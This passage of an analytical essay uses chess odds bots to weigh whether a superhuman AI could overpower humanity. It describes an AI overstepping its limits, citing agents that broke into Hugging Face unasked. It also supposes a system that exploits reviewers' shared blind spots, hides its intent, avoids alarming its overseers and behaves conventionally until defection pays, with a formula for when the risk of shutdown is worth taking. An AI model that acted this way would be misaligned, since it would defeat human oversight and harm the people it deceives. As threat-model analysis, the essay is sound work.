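People make predictable mistakes outside chess too. Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment pressed the wrong key more often near the end of a long task, and the students in Wen and colleagues' study mostly checked programs with simple tests. It is harder to say how predictable mistakes are in war or business, where people often disagree about the right decision even afterwards.

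A chess player also decides alone, whereas people in organisations check one another's work. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous plans. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of these plans. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 10% will get past everyone. Checking therefore protects an organisation well against slips but poorly against shared blind spots, which a system could exploit most reliably.

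In chess, a program can easily learn such mistakes. By December 2025 the queen-odds bot alone had played 698,000 games on Lichess, according to Kaufman. Companies can also collect a lot of data from everyday conversation by recording how users respond to a chatbot's answers. But nobody has data on how governments respond to an AI that is trying to overpower them, so a system would have to infer this from history and other writing. One of titotal's readers thinks that having read nearly everything is a huge advantage in itself. That reading should help more with mistakes people have already described than with blind spots nobody has noticed.

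### Steering events in a noisy world

Lichess describes how Leela makes its opponent's mistakes more likely by choosing pawn structures that few people know. Leela has only one opponent to steer, and nothing but the two players' moves changes the board. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that a system could carry out such elaborate plans in the real world, even though they assume it would far outperform today's people in many fields.

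Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how far ahead a goal lies. Designing a bridge or winning a chess game is a short-term goal, because others can judge the result on its own merits. Running a company for a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. They argue that AI could take control from humanity only if powerful systems with long-term goals existed and were far more useful than any others in several key fields. Otherwise, people could keep up by using AI that has only short-term goals.

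Barak and Edelman doubt that systems with long-term goals would have such an advantage, because extra intelligence becomes less useful the further ahead one plans. A detailed weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple one, but for a particular day next year, neither can do much better than the seasonal average.

Barak and Edelman see a similar pattern in careers. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, top executives should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

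Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system would complete a 10-step plan about 35% of the time but a 50-step plan only about once in 200 attempts, so it would seldom get a reward to learn from on the longer plan. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which a system acting in the real world can't do.

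Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train many powerful systems on short tasks, and they see no reason why such training would consistently produce long-term goals. GPT-3, for example, an early language model trained to predict the next word, could have made its later words very predictable by endlessly repeating "blah". It didn't, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

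Several readers replied to Barak and Edelman on the online forum LessWrong, where the pair said the essay was closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's. The figures on executives are probably the weakest part of the essay. If companies also choose leaders for charisma, for instance, the average executive will be only moderately intelligent, even if more intelligence would help every one of them. We can also infer little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

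The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that resources and technology accumulate. The effect of today's weather fades as conditions return to their seasonal averages, but a fund that earns 7% a year instead of 5% will be about 21% larger after ten years. Barak replied that a simple rule best captures the predictable part of such a trend, and that noise upsets complicated rules more easily. Both points seem right. A system might gain a great deal over decades by following a simple rule such as acquiring resources early, but its human rivals could follow the same rule.

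Another reader pointed out that a system with no advantage in long-term planning would just make short plans where it is strongest, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. The odds bots give this reply some support, since they choose each move afresh and wait for an error rather than following a plan for the whole game. Noise is therefore a stronger objection to a fixed plan than to a system that keeps adjusting. It still makes steering less reliable, because in a complicated world a person's mistake may not matter.

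Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is now out of date, because developers routinely use it to train language models. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The break-in was still closer to the short technical work in which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel than to a strategy lasting years.

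### People with machines of their own

People in a contest with a general AI system would also have AI tools. Barak and Edelman compare a firm run by a person with AI engineers and advisers to a firm run entirely by AI. An adviser can explain a decision by its effect on something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice that works only because every possible reply has an answer. Barak and Edelman think such strategies would bring little benefit in an unpredictable world, so the AI-run firm would have a small advantage at most.

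Chess provides mixed evidence. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because a human partner would no longer make the team stronger than the engine alone.

That would be strong enough against an odds bot. A person with an extra queen who copied Stockfish's moves would almost never lose, because the bot depends on human mistakes. AI tools should therefore protect people better against an opponent that exploits their blind spots than against one that is simply stronger, provided people know when to consult the tools and whether to believe them.

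The tools may also be unreliable. One of Barak and Edelman's readers observed that ChatGPT often fails to do what its users want, which makes it less useful in a contest. Tools trained in similar ways may share a weakness, as copies of KataGo did in misjudging rings of stones. In that case, asking a second AI would do little to correct mistakes the first one made because of that weakness.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position, much like Penrose's puzzle, that Stockfish evaluates as winning although a beginner could see that it is a draw. The post concludes that an AI could have gaps like this and still defeat humanity, much as Stockfish beats every human player. Such gaps rarely affect Stockfish's results because these positions seldom arise. In Go, however, Kellin Pelrine learned to steer KataGo into building a vulnerable ring and won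 almost every game. So people, too, can exploit an opponent's blind spot only if they can steer the contest towards it.

### Would enough material beat intelligence?

titotal's queen-odds games were partly a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. In his view, there was no point in discussing the details of the fight, because one can't expect to win against a superior opponent.

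titotal answered that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish: "All I need is an extra queen." By Miles's reasoning, Stockfish should have beaten titotal without its queen too, but it lost nine games out of ten. titotal concluded that for any level of intelligence there is some disadvantage too large to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for electricity and servers.

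titotal didn't claim to know how large the advantage would have to be. A queen gave titotal 30% more material than Stockfish, but 30% more people would certainly not be enough, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

The odds bots have since overturned the queen-odds result. By the Elo formula, Joel Benjamin's 94% score at queen odds means the bot played like someone rated about 2000 despite the missing queen. A player with titotal's estimated rating of 1100 would have an expected score of less than 1% against it. By the same calculation, Stockfish played at only about 700 against titotal. These figures are crude, because the games differed in many ways and the formula is unreliable for such large gaps. But a program built for the handicap seems to have played over 1,000 points better than Stockfish did. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one player says the queen-odds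 bot almost always beats them.

titotal's general claim survives, since Benjamin did win nearly all his games with an extra queen. But experiments with one program can't tell us what advantage would be safe against another. Anyone who had relied on titotal's result in 2023 would have greatly overestimated how well a queen protects an amateur.

The value of an advantage also depends on who has it. titotal quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, who now works on the odds bots, that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level. Kaufman, rated about 2400, could give a knight to students rated about 1800 and have an even game, so the knight was worth about 600 points to them. For an average eight-year-old, he put it at perhaps 50, because children that age often lose pieces by accident. People have had centuries to learn how to win with extra pieces,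 but they have no experience of using armies or power stations against a hostile AI, so their advantage may be worth less than it looks.

Another of titotal's readers pointed instead to strategy video games, which often give the computer player extra resources at higher difficulty settings. People reliably beat it anyway, so the more intelligent side overcomes a large disadvantage. But these people have usually played the same game many times and can start again whenever they lose.

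Chess players also cannot gain new pieces except by promoting pawns, whereas an AI that started with very little could earn money or persuade people to work for it. Its disadvantage might therefore shrink before any open conflict began.

### Where the world differs from a chessboard

Chess has fixed rules that bind both players. Outside a game, a system could bribe its opponents or break into their computers, while people could cut off its power or change the law. Extra options generally help whichever side is better at finding them, probably the more intelligent one. But people currently control the data centres, and intelligence may not help against some of their moves. titotal gives the example of a missile heading for a server farm at 800 km/h. A reader replied that the AI might by then have found a way to scramble the missile's guidance. The lack of fixed rules seems to favour people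 if they act early, and the system if it has had time to prepare.

Both chess players can see the whole board, so both know when a queen is missing. People might not know that they were in a real conflict with an AI system. titotal counts secret information among the things that favour the more intelligent side, and a reader added that a hostile AI would be unlikely to reveal itself when it was weakest. People can also keep secrets, such as how they monitor a system, and hidden information makes an opponent's habits harder to learn, as it does in poker. On balance, hidden information probably favours the system, because it would know about the conflict first.

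Chess also limits how much a program gains from speed, because it has to wait while its opponent thinks and can only use its speed to search more positions. In a computer network, a fast system could take hundreds of actions before anyone had read a report about the first. Its opponents would also have less time to think, and people do much worse against the odds bots in fast games than in slow ones. Speed would help the system much less with slow physical work, such as building a power station.

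A chess player must move when their turn comes, even if every move makes the position worse. A general system could behave well for years while it waits for a better opportunity. Waiting helps it as long as its position is improving, but people could use the same years to strengthen their defences, and the developers might replace the system before it acted.

The biggest advantage chess gives a machine is feedback. A game gives a clear result, often within minutes, and a program can easily play another. In a real conflict, the results may be slow and ambiguous, and people remember a failed attempt and can refuse to continue. Suppose each attempt to exploit a mistake has a 5% chance of success and the system can make up to 40 attempts. The table shows its overall chance of success if each attempt may also alarm people enough to end the contest.

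| Chance that an attempt ends the contest | Chance that the system succeeds first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 20% |

An odds bot is in the first row because its opponent keeps playing after a failed trap. A general system's need to avoid alarm strongly favours people, if they notice failed attempts and act on them. The system could practise on simulated people instead, but its tactics would depend on the simulation's accuracy. It could also start with activities that give quick feedback and rarely cause alarm, such as persuading individuals in private conversations.

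Chess also has only two players, with opposite interests, whereas a conflict between AI and humanity would involve many people and probably several AI systems, so the minimax guarantee would no longer apply. A system might win over some people by offering them an advantage over others, and titotal accepts that defections and betrayals favour the more intelligent side. But titotal also suggests that people might defeat a much more intelligent AI with the help of a less intelligent one they could control. Having more players favours whoever is better at finding and keeping allies. In Diplomacy, programs that stayed close to human habits were much better at this than one trained only by self-play.

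### Acting like people or surprising them

A general system that needed allies would have a reason to behave as people expect. Familiar behaviour also attracts less attention. During Cicero's 40 online games of Diplomacy, no opponent sent a message indicating that they thought Cicero was a program. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible company board would blindly trust an AI chief executive. One of their readers expects people with AI advisers to do better than an equally capable AI acting alone, because others would be more willing to trust the people.

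Unfamiliar behaviour can be more effective when people are unprepared for it. Lohn (2020), in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, gives an example from the 2018 world championship match. In the second game, Fabiano Caruana surprised Magnus Carlsen with a move he had found with the help of computers. Players had almost entirely ignored the move for centuries, and it may have been weaker than the usual choices. But Carlsen had to work alone against moves that a computer had probably already analysed. According to Lohn, Carlsen later passed up an attractive option for a safer one because he suspected that Caruana was still playing prepared moves.

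KataGo's strange third move had a similar effect on Shin Jin-seo, who became too defensive. Such caution can lose a board game. Lohn points out that in a war, people facing an enemy with better computers could retreat, or create situations for which those computers have little data. He expects people to behave strangely once they realise how badly a computer outmatches them. That would make their mistakes harder to predict, so a system that alarmed its opponents could lose some of the knowledge it relied on.

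Whether a surprising action is worthwhile depends on what the system has to lose. Suppose the action gains G if it goes unchallenged and costs L if it alarms people, which happens with probability a. It is worth taking only if

a < G/(G + L)

If the system would lose nine times as much from a shutdown as it would gain from the action, the action is worthwhile only if the chance of alarm is below 10%. If it would lose only as much as it would gain, a chance of up to 50% is acceptable. A system that expected people to shut it down soon anyway would have little to lose, like a chess player in a lost position, so it would have more reason to gamble.

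A system could also behave conventionally while it needed people's help and stop only when the gain was large. The selfish adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game did something similar, in that it looked like a good partner at first. Exploiting people therefore doesn't have to look alien.

People may not realise that a machine is exploiting them. Someone who loses to an odds bot and feels they played as if tired may blame their own carelessness and see no reason to be wary of the machine.
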